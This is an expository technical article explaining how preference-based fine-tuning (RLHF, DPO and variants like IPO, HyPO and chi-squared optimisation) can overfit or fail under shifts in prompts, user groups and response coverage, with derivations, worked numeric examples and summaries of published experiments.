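# Overfitting in Preference-Based Fine-Tuning: Narrow Scenarios and Skewed User Groups

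## How models learn from preferences, and what overfitting means here

Large language models first learn to predict text, much of it from the public internet. At that stage a model can continue a prompt plausibly but may not answer it well, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by people or stronger models. Preference training, which usually follows, uses comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Comparisons are often easier to collect than good example answers, because many people can tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't write a good one themselves.

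When preference training goes wrong, the model typically ranks nearly all the training comparisons correctly but answers badly on prompts unlike those it trained on, or suits the people who supplied the comparisons better than it suits everyone else. People often call both failures overfitting, though neither is necessarily overfitting in the strict sense. The distinction matters because it determines whether collecting more data will help.

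### From comparisons to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of collecting comparisons. Developers take a set of prompts, sample two answers to each from the fine-tuned model, and ask a labeller which is better. Each resulting preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer recommends a polite acknowledgement and drafts an apology. The rejected answer advises the student to say he was busy, since professors have to deal with it. The pair records which answer the labeller preferred, but not why or by how much.

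*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers as alternatives to lay labellers. It adds that the choice determines which distinctions a model can learn from the data.

To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one answer beats another depends on the difference between their scores:

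$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Zeng and colleagues explain that the formula follows if a judge perceives each answer's true score plus a random disturbance and picks the answer with the higher total. The disturbances must follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own, and adding ten points to every answer to the same prompt changes no prediction.

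A reward model is a neural network, usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer, that learns such scores from the pairs. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(d_\phi)\big], \qquad d_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the pairs and $d_\phi$ is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. A pair on which the two scores are equal costs 0.69. One on which the chosen answer leads by three points costs about 0.05, and one on which it trails by three costs 3.05. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression on score differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, by how well its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies,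 and by the behaviour of the language model that later trains on it.

### RLHF: optimising against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and the symbol $\pi$. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective has two parts:

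$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from it. It is the log of the ratio of the trained policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's, averaged over answers the trained policy produces. Beta sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it trained on, so its scores become unreliable when the policy moves too far from the reference. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers and lose variety.

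RLHF uses two sets of prompts, as Zeng and colleagues explain. One set comes with preference pairs, which train the reward model, and a separate set without comparisons is then used to optimise the language model. The language model can therefore train on subjects that no labeller judged, where the reward model has to extrapolate from the preference data. Whether this helps or harms depends on how accurate the extrapolated scores are.

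### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Deriving DPO from the RLHF objective takes only a little algebra, and Lambert goes through it line by line in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF.

For a single prompt, write the penalty out as an average and the objective becomes

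$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum and leaves the log of one ratio inside the brackets:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These products do not sum to one, so divide them by their total, $Z(x)$. The expression is then a KL divergence plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, which gives the optimal policy directly:

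$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the formula, a smaller beta makes score differences matter more. If one answer scores one point higher than another, optimal training with beta at 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 2.7. With beta at 0.1, it multiplies them by $e^{10}$, or roughly 22,000.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. The way round this is to solve the equation for the reward,

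$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels when one subtracts them. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can report. Replacing the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ by the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, yields the DPO loss:

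$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by the answer's implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative if training has made it less probable. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69.

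Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighting each pair by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This weight is above one half for pairs the model ranks wrongly, and very small but never zero for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF, since it needs no second network and no sampling of new answers. Its drawback comes from the final substitution. In RLHF, the ideal solution has to be the optimal policy for some reward function. Zeng and colleagues point out that DPO drops this requirement, so a wider set of policies minimises the loss, including some that RLHF would never produce.

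### Where preference training sits in current recipes

In 2023, preference training was most of what developers did after supervised fine-tuning. Developers now also use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running the model's code against tests. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the larger model, Super, trains on both kinds of reward at once after supervised fine-tuning, and either a verifier or a reward model scores each answer, depending on the task. NVIDIA then trains several specialist copies. One of them, the "alignment teacher", learns mainly through RLHF, on a blend that includes newly collected preference data. The final model is distilled from all the specialists, with the alignment teacher handling 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second. In the earlier *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026),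 NVIDIA ran RLHF as a separate stage after the verifiable tasks, to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction.

Developers differ in how they use preference training and where the preferences come from. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model, describes using DPO to strengthen reasoning as well as to match human taste. The Olmo 3 preference data studied in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) consists of 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote the chosen answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer, another 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Nobody compared the two answers in the first set of pairs. JetBrains left RLHF out of Mellum2's reinforcement learning because, according to its *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026),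 a program can check every prompt in that stage and a reward model would only add noise. Anthropic still uses human judges. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, but doesn't say how much of it they do.

Reward models have changed too. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) replaces the Bradley-Terry scorer with a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its assessment of two answers. The paper cites findings that such models generalise better. The generative model still learns from human comparisons, so it can inherit gaps in that data.

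### Overfitting in the strict sense

Suppose a company collects 2,000 preference pairs about cooking. Twenty of its engineers judge 100 pairs each. They like short answers, ingredients in grams and oven temperatures to the degree.

After several passes over the data, the model ranks 99% of the 2,000 pairs correctly. The company then writes similar new cooking questions, has the same engineers judge the answers, and finds that the model ranks only 70% of the new pairs correctly. This is overfitting in the strict sense, meaning low error on the training sample and much higher error on new samples from the same source. The model has learned patterns that appeared in the training sample by chance. For example, the chosen answers to the few questions about cast-iron pans may all have used bullet points.

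The 99% was suspicious in any case, because people choose inconsistently, and the Bradley-Terry model allows for this. If the engineers pick the better answer 88% of the time on average, no model can be expected to predict more than 88% of their choices on new pairs. A model that matches 99% of their choices on the training pairs has memorised some of their mistakes.

More of the same data cures this. With 20,000 pairs the accidents wash out, and the two figures might meet at 85%. But suppose that the company now releases its model to the public, who ask about their medicines and their tenancy agreements and who mostly are not engineers. Write $\hat{L}$ for the average loss on the training pairs, $L_P$ for the expected loss on new pairs from the training source $P$, and $L_Q$ for the expected loss on the comparisons that the model's actual users would make. For any trained model,

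$$L_Q = \hat{L} + \underbrace{(L_P - \hat{L})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(L_Q - L_P)}_{\text{shift}}$$

Under standard conditions, and for a model of fixed size, the overfitting term shrinks towards zero as the number of pairs grows, but the shift term need not shrink. More pairs from the engineers give a more exact picture of their views on cooking, but those views differ from what the public needs as much as before.

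### Four places where the data can differ

Training data and use can differ in several ways at once, and it helps to take a comparison apart. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, a paper that proposes a training method robust to such differences, split the process that generates a comparison into stages. A group $g$ supplies a share $\alpha_g$ of the data. Its members bring a prompt $x$, a pair of answers $v$ comes up for that prompt, and a label $s$ records which answer won:

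$$P(g, x, v, s) = \alpha_g\; P_g(x)\; P_g(v \mid x)\; P_g(s \mid x, v)$$

| Factor | In the cooking data | Name for a difference in use |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_g$, the share of each group | Engineers supply every comparison | Group shift |
| $P_g(x)$, the prompts | All concern cooking | Prompt shift |
| $P_g(v \mid x)$, the answer pairs | Both answers come from the model before preference training | Poor response coverage |
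| $P_g(s \mid x, v)$, the labels | Tired engineers sometimes click the wrong answer | Label noise, or a real change of preference |

Jian and Yang observe that standard DPO minimises the average loss on the assumption that all of this is the same in training and in use. They themselves hold the answer pairs constant, since a dataset collected in advance does not change. But training changes the policy, which may then write answers unlike any that the labellers compared.

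Group shift is the easiest to illustrate with numbers. Suppose the engineers choose the recipe in grams over the recipe in cups 90% of the time, while home cooks who don't own a kitchen scale choose it 20% of the time. A model that always ranks grams first agrees with 90% of the engineers' choices. If nine in ten users are such home cooks and the rest are engineers, it agrees with only 27% of all users' choices. Collecting a million more comparisons from engineers might correct the 90% to 89% or 91%, but the 27% would barely change.

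Under prompt shift, by contrast, a model may fail users even when they want exactly what the engineers want. Comparisons of answers to cooking questions cannot distinguish the rule "prefer the short answer with exact figures" from the rule "prefer the useful answer" if both rules pick the same winner nearly every time. The two rules can pick different winners on a question about whether two medicines are safe together. A language model has a great deal of knowledge from earlier training and may well extend the intended rule to a missing scenario, but the comparisons do not guarantee that it will.

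More data removes only part of the error caused by label noise. Suppose an engineer's true preference would favour an answer 90% of the time, but one click in ten is a random slip that records the opposite choice. The recorded rate is then 82%. A larger sample reduces the scatter around 82% but doesn't move the rate back to 90%, so the reward model learns a score difference of 1.5 instead of the true 2.2. The preferred answer still scores higher, as it does whenever fewer than half of the clicks are slips. Jian and Yang place noise and honest disagreement at the same level of their scheme, which makes sense mathematically because both change the distribution of labels. But the remedies have little in common, because a slip has a correct label that could be restored and a difference of taste doesn't.

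Groups and scenarios can also be rare without being absent. If 1% of the comparisons come from home cooks, the company has 20 of them among its 2,000 pairs and would have 2,000 among 200,000. The larger dataset would reduce the sampling error for the small group. Jian and Yang prove, for their own method, a bound on the distance between the learned parameters and the ideal ones. The bound falls roughly with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many comparisons from that group, however many the others supply. But the home cooks' share of an ordinary average loss stays at 1% however large the dataset grows. When one score has to serve people who want opposite things, the larger group largely determines it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces this skew to the convention of treating all annotators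 as though they had the same preferences.

What counts as "more data of the same kind" also depends on whose preferences the model is meant to predict. The cooking set has 2,000 comparisons but only twenty judges. Asking those judges more questions is enough if the aim is to predict only their preferences. To predict the preferences of engineers in general, the company would need more engineers, because one or two people with unusual tastes can skew the results from a sample of twenty, however many questions each person answers.

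A routine check can miss all of this. Developers commonly set aside a random tenth of the pairs and test the model on them. Those pairs come from the same judges and the same kind of prompt as the rest, so the test measures the overfitting term but not the shift term. Holding out every pair from certain people or topics is more informative, but it cannot test topics or groups missing from the collection. For that, experimenters need outside data. They can then compute a generalisation gap, which is performance on data like the training data minus performance on other data. A small gap does not by itself show that a model is good, since a model that does equally badly on both has a gap of zero.

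## How DPO can fit every comparison and still produce bad answers

A model trained with DPO can rank every training comparison correctly and still write bad answers, for two reasons. First, the DPO loss treats a single label as certain, so it keeps falling no matter how much more probable the preferred answer becomes relative to the rejected one. Second, the loss depends only on answers that someone compared, so training can make an unjudged answer far more probable without raising the loss. RLHF starts from the same comparisons but has safeguards that DPO lacks.

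### A single label counts as certainty

Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that the reference policy produces both equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's score is then higher by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. The ideal policy divides this difference by beta and exponentiates the result:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = e^{0.85/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

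With beta at 1, the odds that the model writes the majority's answer rather than the other are 7 to 3, the same as the split among people. With beta at 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, and the model almost never writes the answer that three people in ten prefer. DPO and RLHF both have this optimum even when the 70% can be estimated exactly from the labels, so more data would not make the odds less extreme. This raises a question of fairness when the three in ten belong to a different group from the rest.

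Real datasets rarely reveal the 70%. Most prompts come with one pair and one label, so the observed preference for the chosen answer is 100%. Write $h$ for the log of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of A over B. The margin is then $\beta h$, and the DPO loss on the pair is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta h}\right)$$

The loss falls towards zero as $h$ grows, for any positive beta. It reaches 0.007 at $h = 5$ when beta is 1, or odds of 148 to 1, and at $h = 50$ when beta is 0.1, or odds of about $5 \times 10^{21}$ to 1. A larger beta therefore keeps the model closer to the reference policy if training stops early, but for any beta the loss approaches its minimum only as the odds go to infinity.

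Training can easily produce enormous odds when answers are long. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If both answers have 300 tokens, $h$ reaches 50 when training makes each token of A about 9% more probable and each token of B about 8% less probable.

A single label also misrepresents the majority fairly often. In the example, three labels in ten would favour B, and training would then push the odds without limit towards the answer most people like less. Asking three people instead of one helps only somewhat, because all three would still agree 37% of the time.

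Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, demonstrated the effect on a toy problem with three possible answers and three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. They trained a small policy with DPO for 18,000 steps at several penalty strengths, and it converged on always writing A at every strength. DPO likewise pushes an answer's probability toward zero if the answer appears in the data only as a loser. They expect this to be common in practice, because the possible answers vastly outnumber the comparisons and many answers appear only once.

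Adding more pairs helps only indirectly. With ten thousand more prompts and one label each, every observed preference is still 100%, whereas ten labels on one pair could show that people disagree about it. A network does pool some information across prompts because they share its weights. If thirty of a hundred similar pairs have the opposite label, raising some margins tends to lower others, and the model may settle near the true rate for a while. But a large model usually has enough capacity to memorise the exceptions if training continues.

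RLHF suffers less from this problem, mostly because of how developers train the reward model. The reward model learns from the same loss as DPO, and a single label pushes its score difference towards infinity too. In practice, developers regularise the reward model and stop its training early, so its scores stay finite and beta can still constrain the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe the reward model as underfitted and regard this underfitting as essential to keeping the final policy near the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

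*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) uses an explicit reward model, which DPO omits, but still avoids reinforcement learning. It trains the language model to reproduce the differences between the reward model's scores, a method called distillation. Distillation performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data, especially in a pessimistic version that allows for errors in the reward model.

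### IPO sets a finite target

The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). RLHF and DPO maximise a score that can grow without limit. IPO maximises the probability that the model's answer beats a comparison answer, which cannot exceed 100%, and subtracts the usual KL penalty. With $\tau$ for the strength of the penalty, the loss on a single labelled pair is, up to a constant factor,

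$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Training now has a finite target for $h$, which is 5 at a strength of 0.1. With a uniform reference policy, the ideal odds are then 148 to 1. The margin here is $\tau h$, and its target is one half for every pair under IPO but infinity under DPO.

When people disagree and the data contain many labels on the same pair, labels for A pull $h$ towards 5 and labels for B pull it towards −5. It settles at the weighted average, which is 2 if 70% of the labels favour A. The following comparison of ideal odds assumes two answers, a uniform reference policy and a penalty strength of 0.1.

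| Observed preference for A | Ideal odds under DPO | Ideal odds under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4,800 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 100% | Infinite | 148 to 1 |

IPO's finite target has drawbacks. When every pair has one label, a slight preference and an overwhelming one have the same target, and only labels on similar pairs can distinguish them. The squared loss also rises again beyond the target. If the target is 5 and a model already separates a safe answer from a dangerous one by 9, IPO penalises it as much as a separation of 1, and training pulls the two answers closer together. A developer who wants some answers to be practically impossible has to lower the regularisation penalty, which raises the target for all pairs.

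IPO also changes which answer counts as best. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues constructed a problem with four answers. The first beats a weak rival 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. The second beats each of its three rivals 75% of the time. At a strength of 0.1, DPO favoured the first answer and IPO favoured the second. Most people would prefer IPO's choice. But all of these tests used three or four abstract answers, and the paper leaves language models to future work.

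### Answers that nobody compared

Suppose the model can give three answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison, in which A beat B. Nobody judged C, which might be excellent advice or gibberish. The reference policy writes C 1% of the time. Here are two policies that training might produce with beta at 0.1.

| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (never compared) | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
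|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 98.9% | 0.099% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Policy 2 | 10% | 0.01% | 89.99% | 0.41 | 3.89 |

Both policies rank the training pair correctly, with A 1,000 times as likely as B. The DPO loss depends only on this ratio, so it is the same for both. Yet Policy 2 writes an unjudged answer nine times in ten, and it writes the chosen answer less often than the reference policy did. The KL penalty in RLHF would be larger for Policy 2, which has moved almost six times as far from the reference as Policy 1.

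IPO has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when the data never include one of three answers, infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss. Zeng and colleagues noted that some policies that minimise the DPO loss would never be produced by RLHF. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a similar example, in which the reference policy never writes answer C, yet a policy that writes C 90% of the time still minimises the DPO loss.

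The minimiser a model ends up near depends on how training changes the model. If each answer had its own adjustable score, gradient descent on this pair would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged. By the time A was 1,000 times as likely as B, C's probability would have fallen from 1% to about 0.06%, so the loss by itself doesn't create Policy 2. In a language model, though, all answers share the same weights, and an update that separates A from B can also raise C's probability.

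### Why chosen answers become less likely

During DPO training, the chosen answers often lose probability along with the rejected ones. The margin can still grow if the rejected answers fall faster. In Policy 2, the implicit reward is −0.16 for A and −0.85 for B, so the margin is a healthy 0.69.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. In its simplest example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" often becomes much more likely to answer "Yes". Because the two refusals are similar, an update that lowers the probability of one can also lower the other's, which makes other answers more likely. When the researchers trained a model to refuse unsafe requests, probability likewise moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. They then scored each pair by how similarly the model represents its two answers. Removing the most similar pairs prevented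 this shift more effectively than adding a supervised term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, trace the fall to the gradient of the DPO loss. Writing $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, they derive

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

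If the chosen answer has a probability of 50% and the rejected one 1%, the loss is fifty times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected answer's probability as to the same change in the chosen answer's. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, training increasingly consists of lowering it further. This imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because it disappears when changes are measured in log probability, where the effects on the two answers are equal and opposite. The argument also needs a premise that Yan and colleagues state, that chosen and rejected answers share many words and patterns, so their probabilities tend to fall together.

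They tested the account on a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the comparisons. At first the chosen answers gained probability, but later they lost probability to the two unseen answers. The effect was mild when the network gave the compared answers a fairly high probability at the start, as a model does with answers it wrote itself, and stronger when the network rarely produced the compared answers.

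When DPO lowers the probability of both compared answers, the probability of others must rise, because probabilities sum to one. A theorem in Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, seems to contradict this by stating that a step of DPO training leaves the probability of an answer unchanged if the answer is absent from the data. The theorem cannot hold literally for a language model, but the practical lesson that Pan and colleagues draw is sound. Nothing in the loss favours a good answer that the pairs omit, so such an answer can gain probability only through what the model generalises from other answers.

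Sometimes a developer wants that generalisation. The best answer is often missing from the data, and a model can only make it more likely by taking probability from the answers that are present. Song, Swamy and colleagues construct a case in *The Importance of Online Data* where scores depend linearly on known features of each answer. In this case, DPO lowers the probability of every answer in the data and gives positive probability to the best answer, which is missing from it. A falling likelihood for chosen answers is therefore a reason to inspect what the model now writes, but does not by itself show that training has gone wrong.

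### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues also prove how much response coverage DPO and RLHF require. They assume the compared answers come from the reference policy, and they measure coverage by the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Global coverage means this ratio stays below some constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for every answer and every policy, including one that always gives the same answer, so the reference policy must give every possible answer a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. This is very demanding for language, because a 300-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a total probability of about $10^{-90}$.

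Local coverage is weaker. It bounds the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, with a constant $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ that is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and often much smaller. Let $J$ be the RLHF objective computed with people's true scores, and let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned scores on answers from the reference policy. The shortfall from the best policy $\pi^*$ is then at most of the order

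$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \lesssim C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) \lesssim C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. The proof again uses three answers, of which the reference policy produces only A and B. Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards for these two that are each too low by just 0.01. With beta at 0.1, this error multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905. A and B then have 90.5% of the probability between them, and the remaining 9.5% goes to C. An error of 0.05 would give C 39%. Because the reference policy never produces C, the KL divergence becomes infinite and the objective falls to minus infinity, although the learned rewards are nearly exact wherever there is data. Real language models give every answer some probability, so the divergence would be large instead of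 infinite. Song and colleagues prove a similar failure for IPO.

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but the penalty does not prevent this, because computing it requires samples from the trained policy and DPO never takes any. The derivation replaces the penalty with an algebraic identity that holds when the implicit rewards are right for every possible answer, but training checks them only on the compared answers. RLHF samples from the policy throughout training, so its penalty reflects a drift towards C as soon as the policy starts to write C.

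The guarantee for RLHF holds only if the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits, which developers usually ensure by clipping or normalising them. With scores between −1 and 1 and beta at 0.1, the theorem limits the KL divergence to 20, which still allows some answers to become enormously more probable. The reward model can also be badly wrong about C while its scores stay within the limits, so RLHF is safer than DPO under partial coverage but can still fail. Coverage of answers doesn't help with a new kind of prompt if the pairs include no similar prompts.

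Song and colleagues base a method on this diagnosis, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, it computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of pairs, then has the model write new answers to the prompts and penalises the divergence measured on those answers. It doesn't require labelling the new answers or training a reward model.

HyPO produced better summaries of Reddit posts than DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for general chat. DPO lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. HyPO still did worse than full RLHF on the summaries. The researchers suggest that their theory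 may not fully explain RLHF's advantage, and that a separate reward model may generalise better.

### The 2024 experiments on code and safety

The best-known evidence that DPO does worse when a model's outputs differ from the preference data comes from Xu and colleagues. They compared DPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. One of their tests used APPS, a collection of programming problems with automatic checks. They started from either the pretrained Code Llama 13B, whose programs differ considerably from those in the preference data, or a version fine-tuned on APPS. They measured pass@5, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of five attempts.

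| Method | Reference far from the data (pretrained) | Reference closer to the data (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.24% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 13.8% | 15.1% |

Current models solve much harder programming tasks, so these results matter here mainly for comparing the methods. DPO nearly destroyed the pretrained model's ability to program, while PPO did little damage to the same model. The closer reference prevented this collapse, but DPO added almost nothing to the fine-tuned model's score. That model solved about 12.7% of the problems before any preference training and 12.8% after DPO. The 12.7% is an average of its scores at the three difficulty levels, weighted by the number of problems in each.

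On CodeContest, a harder set of problems, DPO lowered a 34-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to zero, while PPO reached 22.4%. Xu and colleagues report that the model trained with DPO wrote many meaningless fragments of code. These collapses would be expected if DPO shifts probability to answers that were not in the comparisons, although the experiments did not track where the probability went.

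The comparison was not quite even, because on the code tasks PPO received its reward directly from the automatic checks rather than from a reward model trained on preferences. PPO also needed careful tuning. With small batches and none of the other refinements, it lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on the easiest APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. The results show that DPO can fail badly on data very different from the model's own output, but they are weaker evidence of how RLHF with a learned reward model would have done on the same problems.

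Their experiments with safety data did use a learned reward model. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on general instructions gave safe answers 55.4% of the time after DPO. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on safe answers from the preference dataset, the rate after DPO rose to 71.8%. PPO reached more than 99% from either starting point.

Adjusting beta did not close the gap. Xu and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and DPO's score on APPS stayed between 12.0% and 12.6%. On a dataset of conversations, its score from a separate reward model stayed between 0.597 and 0.611. They tested a narrow range of beta values, but the result fits the theory that no value of beta controls the answers outside the pairs.

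### Sampling fresh answers

The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons between answers from the current model. Policy 2 writes C about 90% of the time, so about 18% of pairs sampled from it will compare C with A. If C is bad, the labels will favour A and training will bring C's probability back down. Developers can repeat this cycle of sampling, labelling and training, which is called iterative DPO. Each round requires new labels, which usually come from a reward model.

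Xu and colleagues found that one round of iterated DPO raised the rate of safe answers from 71.8% to 86.7%, and a second raised it to 99.7%. But helpfulness did not recover. On a scale where an existing safety-trained model scores zero, DPO on the original pairs scored −1.62, the iterated versions scored around −3, and PPO scored 4.47. On ordinary conversations, the iterated version closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

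Training on fresh samples from the model didn't solve the problem on code tasks. For APPS, the researchers labelled the model's own programs with automatic checks, which are almost never wrong, and supplied a correct program from the dataset when the model found none. The DPO-trained models still did no better than the fine-tuned ones at any of three sizes. Poor coverage can't be the only explanation, since the data included the model's own output.

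A small share of fresh data may be enough to help in chat. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their pairs with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself. The score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for answer length, rose from 34.5 to 39.4. Replacing 20% gave a score of 39.2. The same replacement added only about two points when the chosen answers were poor, and it slightly lowered the score on a truthfulness test when they were good.

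### Distrusting answers with little data

Sampling takes a lot of resources, and some developers have only a fixed dataset. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO fails on such datasets largely because it uses them poorly, rather than because they lack the necessary information. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. If an answer becomes 1,000 times more probable than under the reference policy, its log ratio is just 6.9.

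Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, adds the ratio itself. Wherever the DPO loss contains $\log z$, with $z = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the new loss contains

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

The change limits how far the ideal policy can move. If scores range from 0 to 1 and beta is 0.1, ordinary KL regularisation allows an answer to become up to about 22,000 times more probable, while the new penalty limits the increase to a factor of about 11, up to constants. The method also clips the margin, so a single label can't keep pushing two answers apart indefinitely.

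The extra term also breaks the tie between the two policies in the three-answer example, because the loss now depends on A's probability as well as on its ratio to B's. The new loss is 0.34 for Policy 1, which mostly writes A, and 0.40 for Policy 2, which mostly writes C.

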